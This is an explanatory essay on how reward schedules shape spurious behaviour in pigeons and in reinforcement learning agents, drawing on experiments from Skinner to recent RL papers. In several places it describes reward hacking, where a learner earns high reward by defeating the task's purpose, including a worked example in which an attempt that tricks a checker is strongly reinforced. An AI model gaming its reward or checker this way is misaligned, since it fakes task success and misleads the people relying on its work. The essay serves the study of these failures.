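# How reward schedules shape exploit-seeking in reinforcement learning agents

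## Reward schedules, spurious behaviour and exploits: what the terms mean in two fields

A reward schedule is the rule that sets when, how often and for what behaviour a learner receives a reward. The term comes from experimental psychology. Since the 1930s, psychologists have varied the rule while keeping the animal and the food the same, and have watched rats and pigeons speed up, slow down, persist or develop useless rituals. Machine learning researchers choose a similar rule when they train a program by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Some programs learn to collect a high score without doing the task their designers intended.

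Research on animal learning and research on reinforcement learning both have evidence on whether the way a trainer delivers reward, apart from what the trainer means to reward, can lead a learner to learn the wrong behaviour. But the two fields use overlapping words for different things, and carelessly translating terms between them can turn a sound finding about pigeons into a false prediction about software.

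### The basic schedules

Skinner came upon reward schedules around 1930, when he ran short of food pellets and stopped rewarding his rats for every press of a bar. In *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Ferster and Skinner (1957) reported about 70,000 hours of recorded behaviour, mostly from pigeons pecking a lit disc, the "key", for grain. They used "reinforce" to mean following a response with something that makes that response more likely, such as food for a hungry bird.

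Continuous reinforcement gives a pigeon food for every peck, while extinction gives it no food however often it pecks. "Extinction" also refers to the decline in responding that follows. When continuous reinforcement ends, a pigeon typically pecks rapidly at first, then slows down. Partial reinforcement falls between the two, rewarding a behaviour only some of the times it occurs.

On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of responses. On a fixed ratio of 100, the hundredth peck since the last reward earns food. The bird tends to pause after eating and then peck fast and evenly until the next reward, at three or four pecks a second on a ratio of 20. Large ratios strain the animal, and on a ratio of 875 one bird sometimes waited six hours before it started again. On a variable ratio of 100, the required number of pecks varies unpredictably around an average of 100. Birds typically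 peck at a high rate with little pausing, although at an average of 360 one of two birds worked only in short bursts.

An interval schedule rewards the first response made after a period of time has passed. On a five-minute fixed interval, the first peck after five minutes earns food and earlier pecks earn nothing. The bird pauses after eating, then pecks faster as the five minutes near their end. On a variable interval averaging three minutes, the bird cannot tell when the next food is due, and it settles into a steady, moderate rate. One pigeon on a variable-interval schedule made about 87,000 pecks in a 14-hour session. Birds can also keep pecking long after the food stops. One bird with hundreds of hours on such schedules made about 16,000 further pecks before its rate collapsed, while another, with 30 hours, made little more than 1,000. Ferster and Skinner say that most of these extinction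 records came from equipment failures, so they are not a planned comparison.

On a time schedule, a clock delivers food whatever the animal does, either at fixed intervals, such as every minute (fixed time), or at varying intervals that average a minute, for example (variable time). Psychologists call this response-independent reward, and Skinner's famous pigeons developed their rituals under it. Ferster and Skinner saw the typical result while getting birds used to the food tray. A bird that received free food came to stand beside the tray, because it had often been standing there when food arrived. They advised anyone who used a clock at this stage to make its timing irregular, to avoid accidentally training stereotyped movements.

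*Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions* (Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues, 2021) describes these rules by how the rate of reward depends on the rate of responding. On a variable-time schedule, the graph is a flat line because responding doesn't affect the rate of reward. On a variable ratio of *n*, it is a straight line through zero with slope 1/*n*, so doubling the pecks doubles the food. On a variable interval, the curve rises and then levels off because pecking faster can't make the next reward available sooner. Most rewards in machine learning resemble the ratio case, since they depend on what the program does and rarely on elapsed time alone.

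The shape of that curve affects behaviour even when the amount of food is the same. Ferster and Skinner wired two boxes together. A pigeon in one box worked on a variable ratio, and each time it earned food, the next peck by a pigeon in the other box also produced food. Both birds therefore ate about equally often and at nearly the same moments, but only the first could get food sooner by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the first bird averaged two to three pecks a second and the second slightly less than one. This evidence is thin because it rests on one pair. In a second pair, the lead bird all but stopped pecking once the ratio schedule began.

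In their explanation, each schedule ends up rewarding a pecking speed that the experimenter didn't require, because of what the bird happens to be doing when food arrives. On an interval schedule, time keeps elapsing while the bird pauses, so the next peck is more likely to produce food, and the schedule rewards slow pecking. On a ratio schedule, pausing gains nothing. If the bird pecks in clusters, the rewarded peck will usually fall inside a cluster, so the schedule rewards fast pecking.

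### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, the learner is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, usually expressed as a set of probabilities. Training consists of many separate attempts, or episodes, and the rewards from one episode add up to its return. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses a very small version of this setup. An agent sees some information about a moving target, chooses a sequence of velocities, and receives a return that depends mostly on where it ends up. The learning rule, which dates from 1992, shifts the policy towards the actions the agent tried, in proportion to the return that followed.

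Most systems first subtract an average:

advantage of an attempt = its return − the learner's average return

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times, and a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If seven fail and the eighth tricks the checker, the trick has an advantage of +0.875, more than each correct answer had when two attempts succeeded. The calculation uses only the scores, regardless of how the attempts earned them.

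In the most common usage, sparse reward is given only for full success, usually at the end of an attempt, while dense reward is given for partial progress or intermediate steps. Dense reward need not be larger in total. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) trains an agent to choose a series of experiments and scores how informative the series has been. The sparse version gives the agent this score once, after the last experiment. The dense version gives it the change in score after each experiment, and because the intermediate terms cancel, these rewards add up to exactly the same final score. The agent still learned markedly better with dense reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained an agent to reach a target orientation, sparse reward slowed learning but led to the same final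 performance.

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a learner towards the real goal. Its users have long known that a stopping place on the way can become more attractive than the goal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recommends dense rewards, but the best one its method found avoided this risk by keeping every intermediate reward negative. A second dense reward, which barely separated the best actions from the rest, performed much worse.

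### Spurious behaviour and exploits

Spurious behaviour is behaviour that a learner keeps up although it has no effect on the reward. The animal literature calls it superstition. Ferster and Skinner saw it when they trained pigeons by hand to peck a key, giving food for movements that came closer and closer to a peck. If the experimenter's timing was poor, the bird received food as its head swung past the key, and it developed a pendulum-like swing. The swing could persist long after pecks alone earned food, and it took so much time that the bird could not peck quickly.

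An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward while defeating the purpose of the task. Machine learning researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Pigeon experiments had a similar problem. To encourage fast pecking, an experimenter might set the equipment to deliver food whenever two pecks fall within a small fraction of a second. Ferster and Skinner advised against this because they found that, even with sound electrical contacts, it tends to reward pecks that make the key vibrate, so that one peck can be counted as several. They preferred to measure speed over a longer run of pecks, which in effect corrects the reward.

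Preventing an exploit reduces the reward, while preventing a spurious behaviour does not. A bird stopped from head-swinging gets food as before, or faster, but a bird stopped from key-rattling loses food that the rattling was earning. Most of the animal work on schedules and misdirected behaviour concerns spurious behaviour, and most of the machine learning work concerns exploits, so a result from one literature does not automatically apply to the other.

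Whether a behaviour is an exploit or a mistake sometimes depends on the size of the rewards. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find and remember an invisible path across a grid, with a reward of 1 for success. In one version, the agent also earned a tiny reward, ε, each time it stepped back onto a tile it already knew. If the agent discounts future reward by a factor γ per step, pacing over known tiles forever is worth at most ε/(1 − γ). With the paper's values (ε = 0.1/128 and γ = 0.995), that is about 0.16, which is less than the reward for success, so pacing is a mistake even under the reward as written. If ε were ten times larger, the total would be about 1.56. An agent that maximised its score would then delay finishing for as long as it could, and the pacing would be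 an exploit.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on reinforcement learning use "sparse reward" for at least three conditions, and any of them can occur without the others.

Vastola and Rajan use the term "temporal sparsity" when an agent is rewarded at only a few moments within an attempt. For example, a chess program that learns only at the end whether it won must work out which of its many moves deserve the credit.

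*Few rewarded attempts.* In this case, the learner hardly ever succeeds. How often it succeeds depends as much on the learner as on the scoring rule, since the same rule can reward nine in ten attempts by a strong model and one in a thousand by a weak one. The relevant measure is often the honest success rate, the share of attempts that earn the reward by doing the task as intended. One cause of a low rate is that few actions earn a reward, which Vastola and Rajan call spatial sparsity.

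Under *all-or-nothing scoring*, partly correct work earns nothing. *MDP Playground* (2019), a test environment for learning algorithms, has a setting that gives a fraction of the reward for completing a fraction of the correct sequence. With the setting off, only the complete sequence earns reward. The paper compares this to tennis, where only the finished serve earns the point but a player can take satisfaction in a good toss.

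These conditions can affect learning very differently. In Vastola and Rajan's model, the number of time steps per attempt barely affects how long the agent takes to learn to reach the target. Rewarding only the end of an attempt mostly adds a later phase in which the agent refines its route. A small target slows learning far more. Learning time grows roughly as e^(E/2)/E, where E is the square of the starting distance, measured in units of the target's effective size (its width combined with the spread of the agent's exploration). Doubling that distance from three units to six multiplies learning time by more than a hundred thousand. The model is deliberately simple, and the slowdown is much milder when the information the agent sees varies enough between attempts.

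Timing did matter in a harder setting. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, studied teams of agents that must block laser beams for one another to reach an exit. Adding a reward for crossing each beam made the agents learn much faster, and they learned better with shorter delays between crossing and reward, over a range of zero to four steps. In the pursuit model, later movements can make up for any early error because only the sum of the movements counts. A team that never crosses the beams cannot recover in this way, which may be why the two results differ.

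Molinghen and Lenaerts also supply a formal definition. Picture a task as a network of states joined by transitions, each transition being one action that leads from one state to another. Then

reward density D = |E⁺| / |E|

where E is the set of all transitions and E⁺ the set of those that pay more than the base reward, which is usually zero. A task has sparse reward if D is above zero but far below one. In their example 3 of 101 transitions lead to the goal, so D = 3/101, or about 0.03. The phrase "more than the base reward" does real work. The agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* received −1 at every step and +100 at the target, so a number arrived at every moment, but since −1 is the base, only the final +100 counts and the reward is sparse.

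Density is a poor guide to difficulty. When Molinghen and Lenaerts removed up to four unrewarded transitions from their example, raising D to 3/97, a randomly moving agent found the exit less often. D depends only on the map, not on which parts of it a learner visits, so it measures none of the three conditions exactly.

The density of a reward also does not specify which behaviour it rewards. On the invisible path, Malegaonkar and colleagues compared two dense rewards of matched frequency, one for forward progress and one for stepping back onto known tiles. Without an exploration bonus, agents with memory succeeded in 26 to 75 per cent of trials when progress was rewarded, 14 to 20 per cent when only success was rewarded, and 2 to 7 per cent when revisiting was rewarded. The two dense rewards also differed greatly in size, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to the rewarded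 behaviour alone. The drop below the success-only rate is more informative, because the rewards for revisiting were tiny and left the best policy unchanged. This drop is consistent with agents settling for small, certain rewards, although success rates alone cannot show what the agents did instead.

### Which animal procedure matches which condition

A large fixed ratio most closely matches having few rewarded moments within an attempt. If an attempt consists of 100 pecks, only the last one brings food.

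When a program is rewarded for only a few of its attempts, the arrangement looks like partial reinforcement, and in particular like a procedure that Ferster and Skinner call percentage reinforcement. A bird completes 50 pecks, and then food follows on a random 20 per cent of occasions and darkness on the rest. But the bird's unrewarded runs are just as good as its rewarded ones, whereas a program's unrewarded attempts have usually failed. The true equivalent for a program would be a checker that withholds reward at random from correct answers. Results about partial reinforcement apply most directly to that case, and only loosely to a program that faces hard problems.

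All-or-nothing scoring corresponds to what Ferster and Skinner call a conjunctive schedule, which gives a reward only when every requirement is met. For example, the schedule might require that five minutes have passed and that the bird has pecked 300 times.

Continuous reinforcement and dense reward both deliver reward often, but they reward different things. Continuous reinforcement rewards every instance of one complete behaviour, the peck, and gives nothing for half a peck. Its machine equivalent is an outcome reward that arrives every time the agent succeeds. A dense shaped reward is given for other behaviours on the way to the goal, and the learner could come to do any of these for its own sake. The proper animal counterpart is training by hand, with food for each closer approach to the key, and this kind of training produced the head-swinging. Moving an animal from continuous to partial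 reinforcement changes how often a behaviour is rewarded, while moving a program from dense to sparse reward changes which behaviours are rewarded, so an experiment on one change cannot stand in for an experiment on the other.

### What the competing views predict

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the link between reward schedules and misdirected behaviour. Some could be true together, but they make different predictions. One depends on baseline frequency, meaning how often a model shows a behaviour before reward training begins.

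| View | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Accidental reward | Whatever a learner happens to be doing when reward arrives becomes more frequent, so learners on the same schedule drift into different rituals |
| Existing habit | Reward brings out what the learner already tends to do, so baseline frequency predicts which exploits spread |
| Dense and shaped rewards create exploits | Exploits increase as designers add payments for intermediate steps |
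| Scarce reward drives learners towards exploits | Exploits increase as the honest success rate falls, even under an unchanged scoring rule |
| The flaw and the learner's ability matter most | Exploits appear wherever the reward has a flaw that the learner can find, whether reward is dense or sparse |
| Irregular reward makes unwanted behaviour last | Once reward stops, behaviour that paid only sometimes outlasts behaviour that paid every time |

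## Two explanations of behaviour that earns nothing: accidental reward and existing habit

A hungry pigeon that receives free food at regular times often starts turning in circles, bobbing its head or pacing along a wall, although none of this brings the food any sooner. Psychologists have explained this in two ways. The food may accidentally strengthen whatever the bird happened to be doing, or frequent food may bring out food-seeking habits that the bird already had. Someone who knew the learner well could predict which behaviour will take hold only if existing habit is the cause.

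### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner proposed the accidental-reward explanation in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept pigeons at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed a response so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on how often it occurred. One bird made two or three anticlockwise turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these responses had been noticeable before the regular feeding began.

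Skinner explained the behaviour as a feedback loop. The bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the hopper appeared. If the next food comes before that tendency fades, the bird is more likely than before to be making the same movement, and a second coincidence strengthens the tendency further. The movement doesn't have to cause the food, as long as the food follows it closely in time.

The loop also explains why the interval matters. Two seconds after eating, a pigeon is almost always near the hopper and facing it, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage. A short interval therefore makes a repeated coincidence more likely, and it leaves less time for unrewarded repetitions that would weaken the response. An interval of fifteen seconds was very effective at producing rituals, and a minute was much less effective. Once a ritual was established, though, Skinner could stretch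 the interval, in one case to two minutes, with no sign that the ritual was weakening.

Skinner's most detailed record concerns one bird that received free food every minute. Its ritual began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and grew, over many hours, into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped hopping. The hop returned when the free food resumed. After he extinguished it again, free food produced a different ritual, a walk around the cage, and the hop never returned. Chance would produce this kind of change, but it was observed in only one bird.

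Skinner qualified the accidental-reward explanation by noting that pigeons behave in a fairly uniform way after a meal, so delivering food every 15 seconds in effect rewards the limited set of things they tend to do 15 seconds after eating. Later critics built on this point.

His report also left out much that a reader would need to check the explanation. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that it gives neither the number of sessions nor any measure of how close each response came to the food. The second omission is more serious because the whole explanation depends on that closeness.

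### Three earned rewards, then free food

Neuringer (1970) gave inexperienced pigeons food for their first three pecks at a key. After that, food came at irregular times whatever they did, and the birds kept pecking.

FORRT's *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of Neuringer's experiment, from 1989, and records it as successful. In Neuringer's apparatus, each peck produced a flash of light, which might have become rewarding in its own right and kept the birds pecking. The birds in the 1989 replication saw no flash and still kept pecking, which ruled out that explanation.

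This is the best support for the coincidence account, because it shows how few pairings of a response with food are enough, but it has two weaknesses. First, the 1989 team found that free food rarely, if ever, arrived at the same moment as a peck. "Accidental pairing" must then mean something looser, such as food within a few seconds of a peck, and many other things a pigeon does would also fit that definition. Second, pecking is how pigeons eat, so the experiment doesn't show whether free food would have sustained an arbitrary movement equally well.

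### The behaviour closest to the food

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded which behaviour occurred at each second between feedings, which Skinner had not done. An observer pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of behaviour, such as flapping, preening, turning a quarter circle or pecking the floor.

Four pigeons received free food on two schedules, one every 12 seconds and the other at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds. Each bird had 72 to 137 daily sessions on these schedules, with 64 feedings a session. Two of these birds, and two others that had never had free food in the experiment, worked on a 12-second fixed-interval schedule, which required a peck for food.

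The behaviour fell into two classes. *Interim activities* occurred soon after a feeding, when no more food was due. They varied from bird to bird and included turning, flapping, side-stepping along the wall and pecking at the floor. The *terminal response* began later, six to eight seconds after the last meal on the 12-second schedule, and usually continued until food arrived. Under free food, every bird's terminal response was pecking at the wall that held the feeder, with one temporary exception. Requiring a peck for food barely changed the pattern.

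Terminal responding also varied with the chance of food. The irregular schedule happened to contain no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds would get no food for several more. Two birds pecked a little less during that gap.

The way pecking began is the strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation. In their early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. This was also what they were most often doing when food arrived, so accidental reward should have strengthened it more than any other behaviour. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. Bird 49 switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked before. Once a bird started to peck, it never changed to another terminal response over 45 to 140 further sessions.

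Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that Skinner had mixed interim activities and terminal responses together. Interim activities can be more striking, especially early in training, and an observer might well take them for the ritual. But they rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them. Skinner's hopping bird was probably showing a terminal response, since it hopped faster as the next meal approached.

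For the terminal response they considered *stimulus substitution*, the idea that a signal for food comes to evoke the same reaction as food. Here the signal would be the passage of time and the reaction would be pecking. They drew on other researchers' experiments, in which pigeons began to peck a key that lit up for a few seconds before free food. The birds kept pecking even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, which accidental reward cannot explain.

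They did not think substitution was enough either, because it does not explain why the birds pecked at the wall and not into the feeder, or why other pigeons had for long periods kept up rituals that involved no pecking. They proposed that the animal's species, its past and the situation supply a set of candidate behaviours, and that reward's role is only to eliminate most of them, much as natural selection works on variation that it did not create.

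Bird 49 complicates applying this theory to machines. A researcher who had counted its behaviours in the first week would have wrongly predicted that head-in-feeder would become dominant. The "habit" that did become dominant was part of the pigeon's repertoire but had not yet appeared under free food. Measuring baseline frequency over a short period can miss such a habit completely.

### Nine experiments against both accounts

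In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas tried to explain why Skinner had seen varied rituals while Staddon and Simmelhag had seen pecking. They disagreed with both earlier explanations. They usually tested groups of four female White Carneaux pigeons in a large chamber, giving free food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day, for about 20 days.

In Experiment 1 all four birds behaved almost identically. They sometimes circled away from the feeder after eating. Then they returned to the feeder wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts until food came. This "wall-directed" behaviour emerged within the first two sessions. The similarity between the birds is hard to explain as coincidence. Stimulus substitution also fits poorly, because none of the birds pecked the wall.

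Experiments 2 to 5 tested the coincidence account by changing what had earned food in the past or what earned it now.

- *Experiment 2* gave an arbitrary response a head start. The researchers trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, using earned food, and then switched to free food. The trained response soon declined and wall-directed behaviour took over, although the birds trained to turn still moved around more than the others.
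- *Experiment 3* repeated Skinner's test with the hopping bird on four pigeons. After 12 sessions without food, free food returned. All four birds went back to the same wall-directed behaviour.
- *Experiment 4* made the accidental connection real: a bird that stayed near the feeder for three seconds got food. If weak, accidental reward had been sustaining the behaviour, reliable reward should have increased it sharply. When the researchers held the rate of feeding constant, they found no consistent change.
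- *Experiment 5* did the opposite and withheld food from any bird that was near the feeder wall. Four new birds all developed wall-directed behaviour anyway. One kept it up at the cost of its food. Another took to standing nearly still to one side, and the other two increasingly circled or bobbed towards the middle of the chamber. These replacements were all behaviours that the researchers had already seen under free food.

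In the next three experiments, the researchers tried to produce the missing pecks. Shortening each feeding from five seconds to two made no difference. When they tried another breed, the White King, one of the four birds pecked persistently. When they ran White Carneaux for 50 sessions, two of the four birds pecked in about a fifth of observations, but both spent more time on other wall-directed behaviour. In Experiment 9, the researchers moved the feeder from the wall to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds walked around it with their heads towards the ground, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain. The other two still directed much of their behaviour at a wall.

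Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers the search behaviour typical of the species, and that the surroundings determine which parts of it appear. They could not say what wall-directed behaviour was for, but noted that it resembled the way young pigeons beg for food. They also accepted that reward could modify the final form of the behaviour. Experiment 5 supports this, since three of the four birds reduced the behaviour that was losing them food.

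Experiment 2 appears to contradict Neuringer, whose birds kept pecking. Timberlake and Lucas suggested that a lit key is a natural target for a pigeon, so training links the peck to ordinary feeding, and frequent food can then trigger it. Their own birds had learned over three days to peck a bare wall. If this explanation is right, three earned rewards were enough to keep Neuringer's birds pecking because pecking a lit key already suited them.

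### When habit costs the animal its food

Animals sometimes drift into old habits even when this loses them food. Keller and Marian Breland were psychologists who trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species for shows, zoos and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes this drift as a "clear and utter failure of conditioning theory".

"The Misbehavior of Organisms" (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon trained to drop coins into a metal box for food. With one coin, it was slow to let go. With two, it rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the box, sometimes for minutes, and the rubbing got worse over time although it earned nothing. Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank did it quickly at first, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the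 air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and one pig no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for the way a learned behaviour shifts, with continued training, towards whatever the species does to get food.

The pigs' rooting lowered their reward, so accidental reward does not easily explain it. Food eventually followed the rooting, but it came much sooner when pigs delivered quickly without rooting, so reward should have favoured quick delivery over time.

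The Brelands allowed that accidental reward, Skinner's explanation, might account for one of their cases. They had wanted chickens to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds before receiving food, but more than half began to scratch vigorously at the platform. The Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" exhibit, in which a bird might make over 10,000 needless scratches in a three-hour day. About another quarter of the chickens developed other behaviours, such as pecking at spots. The Brelands also noted that chickens and their relatives scratch the ground before eating, and accidental reward would be unlikely to produce the same behaviour in more than half the birds.

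*The Misbehavior of Organisms* defended conditioning as a practical method but criticised the assumption that an animal arrives at training as a blank slate. Marian Breland Bailey recalled in Cattle Dog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* that some behaviour analysts thought the Brelands had abandoned the field. Skinner thought so too at first, but he and the Brelands later made up.

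### Later replications and replies

The most useful later experiment partly supported both explanations. *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* (Eldridge, Pear and colleagues, 1988) reports an experiment that used two cameras and a computer to track the heads of three pigeons. When the birds received free food every 15 seconds, they showed the wall-directed behaviour that Timberlake and Lucas had described. The researchers then trained a response new to all three birds, which was to raise the head into an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the chamber. After this training, they returned to free food for 20 to 33 sessions.

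The birds settled into a sequence of moving towards the old target after eating, then returning to the feeder wall before the next meal. Two birds did this reliably and the third less so. Past reward still affected what they did early in the interval, but just before food they went back to their original pattern. But on the simplest version of Skinner's account, reward should most strengthen whatever comes right before the food. Eldridge and colleagues suggested a subtler version, *superstitious chaining*, in which the trip to the target persists as the first link in a chain that ends in food.

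Experiments on other birds have favoured the habit explanation. *Superstition revisited* (Fernandez and Timberlake, 2020) reports four experiments with male and female pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. The birds showed no individual rituals, only the foraging behaviour typical of their species. One of the two researchers had proposed the theory they were testing. All the subjects were birds, so the result is weak evidence about mammals.

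Other researchers have tested whether pigeons can tell when they did not cause an event. In a 1978 experiment by Killeen, a lit key sometimes went dark because the pigeon pecked it and sometimes did so on its own. The bird then pecked one of two side keys to indicate whether it had caused the change, and was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), repeated this with six pigeons and added two other events, a short blackout and a delivery of food. The birds were most accurate when the key went dark, less accurate after a blackout and least accurate after food. They tended to claim credit only when the key for that answer was on the side they already preferred.

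Gomes-Ng and colleagues take this as evidence that superstition comes from bias, not from an inability to detect cause and effect. But their result doesn't rule out Skinner's explanation, because his experiment used food, and pigeons are worst at judging what caused food to appear.

Andy Lattal, a psychologist who worked on the 1989 replication, wrote in Aubrey Daniels' *Are We Superstitious About "Superstitious" Behavior?* that many researchers still find accidental reward the simplest explanation of the results. He added that findings depend partly on the details of the chamber and on whether researchers watch the birds early or late in training.

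The evidence that existing habit determines which behaviour appears under free food is much stronger than the evidence for accidental reward. It comes from several laboratories, and it held up when experimenters directly tried to change the behaviour. The case for accidental reward is strongest where an animal first earned food for a response and then received it for free, as in Neuringer's experiment and in the early part of the interval for Eldridge's birds. In both, earned food had already established the behaviour.

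### How an accident could happen in a program

Skinner's account only partly fits a program, even though a program, unlike a pigeon, has no instincts that could explain its behaviour instead. The standard learning rule for a policy can strengthen behaviour by accident, but it lacks the feedback loop that Skinner described.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, and receives a reward of 1 whichever it picks. The policy stores a preference for each action, and the gap between the preferences sets the probabilities:

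P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(preference for A − preference for B))

Both preferences start at zero, so each action has a probability of 0.50. After each choice, the basic policy-gradient rule changes each preference by

step size × reward × (1 if the agent chose that action, otherwise 0, minus the action's current probability)

If the step size is 0.1 and the agent happens to choose A, its preference for A rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, and its preference for B falls by 0.05. This opens a gap of 0.1 between the two preferences and raises P(A) from 0.50 to about 0.525. The agent is now more likely to choose A because it was rewarded after choosing A, even though B would have earned the same reward.

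Had it chosen B, the change would have been equal and opposite, so the expected update is zero. This holds for any policy when reward is a constant, because the probabilities of all the actions must always add up to 1:

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇ is the direction in which the learning rule shifts the policy's parameters. The sum stays at zero when multiplied by a constant reward.

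At the next step, P(A) is 0.525, so the agent is slightly more likely to choose A again. But another A would widen the preference gap by only 0.095, while a B would narrow it by 0.105. The more frequent action gets more boosts, but each boost is smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly on average. The gap therefore wanders at random instead of reinforcing itself as it would in Skinner's loop.

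Random drift can still change a policy substantially. After 100 such updates, a typical agent would choose A with a probability of about 0.7 or 0.3, and agents that started out identical would come to prefer different actions. This resembles the variety Skinner reported in his birds.

Subtracting the average reward removes the effect. The average is 1 and every attempt scores 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy stays at 0.50. Researchers call this subtracted number a *baseline* (unrelated to baseline frequency). They usually justify it as a way to reduce noise in learning, but *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that a low baseline also makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it just did, while a high one makes it less likely to. With a baseline of 2 in the example above, choosing A would lower A's probability to about 0.475.

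*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency with a *committal rate*. Imagine that the agent samples the same action a at every step t. The committal rate is the largest power α for which

t^α × (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows. In the worked example without a baseline, the probability of the neglected action shrinks roughly as 5/t, so the committal rate is 1. With the average subtracted, that probability never moves and the rate is 0. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that this restraint may matter more than the reduction in noise.

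The remedy works completely only when the reward is constant and the learner knows the average. If a coin toss decides each reward, as in some experiments with language models, the average is 0.5 but each reward is either 0 or 1. Choosing A and winning the toss raises P(A) from 0.50 to 0.5125, while choosing A and losing lowers it by the same amount. The expected change is still zero, but the outcome of each toss moves the policy.

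Ordinary training with real rewards has a closer counterpart to Skinner's coincidence. In the earlier example, the model succeeded in two of eight attempts, with an advantage of +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If both correct answers and one of the failures contain the same pointless flourish, the advantages of those three attempts add up to 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = +1.25. Training will then tend to make the flourish more common, although it did nothing to solve the problem. A flourish unrelated to success should gain nothing on average over many problems, but it may gain a good deal over a few.

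Larger batches help for the same reason. If the agent with two actions averages 100 choices into one update at the same step size, that update typically moves P(A) by about 0.0025, a tenth as much as a single choice would. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) reports that the developers increased the batch size to prevent superstition. Every member of a team received the same reward, so an agent was often rewarded for something a teammate had done. The paper describes such agents as susceptible to superstition and refers to the same idea in animals.

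A large language model's policy can also drift without any coincidental reward, because the software that generates the model's attempts and the software that updates the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) found that, under such a mismatch, setting the net advantage to zero only delayed a runaway rise in the randomness of the model's choices. In runs of 100 steps, either rescaling the probabilities on the learner's side or cancelling the drift at every step prevented this rise. The drift makes the policy more scattered, whereas a superstitious policy would settle into repeating a behaviour. Still, the finding shows that the result for two actions does not guarantee that a large system's policy will stay unchanged.

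### The walk to the far corner

The best-known machine case is in *"Superstition" in the Network*, for which Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small video games with misleading rewards. In one game, Invest, the player collects a few coins and can give some to one of three bankers, who disappears and later returns with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible.

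The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points with A2C, a common method that combines a policy with a learned estimate of how much reward to expect. All five learned to collect the coins, invest with the green banker, run to a far corner on the right-hand side and wait there. When the banker returned, the agent ran back, invested again and went back to the corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The trip had no effect on the payout and wasted time, because an agent that waited beside the banker could have reinvested sooner.

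Bontrager and colleagues give two explanations for why the agent walks to the corner after investing. The first is that it happened to wander there before the money came, and then kept going back. They compare this to Skinner's pigeons. The second is that the walk works as a timer. Crossing the board takes about as long as the green banker takes to pay, so the agent's position shows how much of the delay has passed.

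The timer explanation fits the evidence better. If the behaviour came from chance, the five separately trained agents should have gone to different places, just as Skinner's birds supposedly developed different rituals. Yet all five went to the far right, and chance may have determined only whether they went to the top or the bottom. The order of learning also supports this explanation. Early in training, the agents invested with all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss and stopped using the blue banker first, then the red and finally the green. They later resumed investing only with the green banker, the one whose delay matched the time needed to walk across the board.

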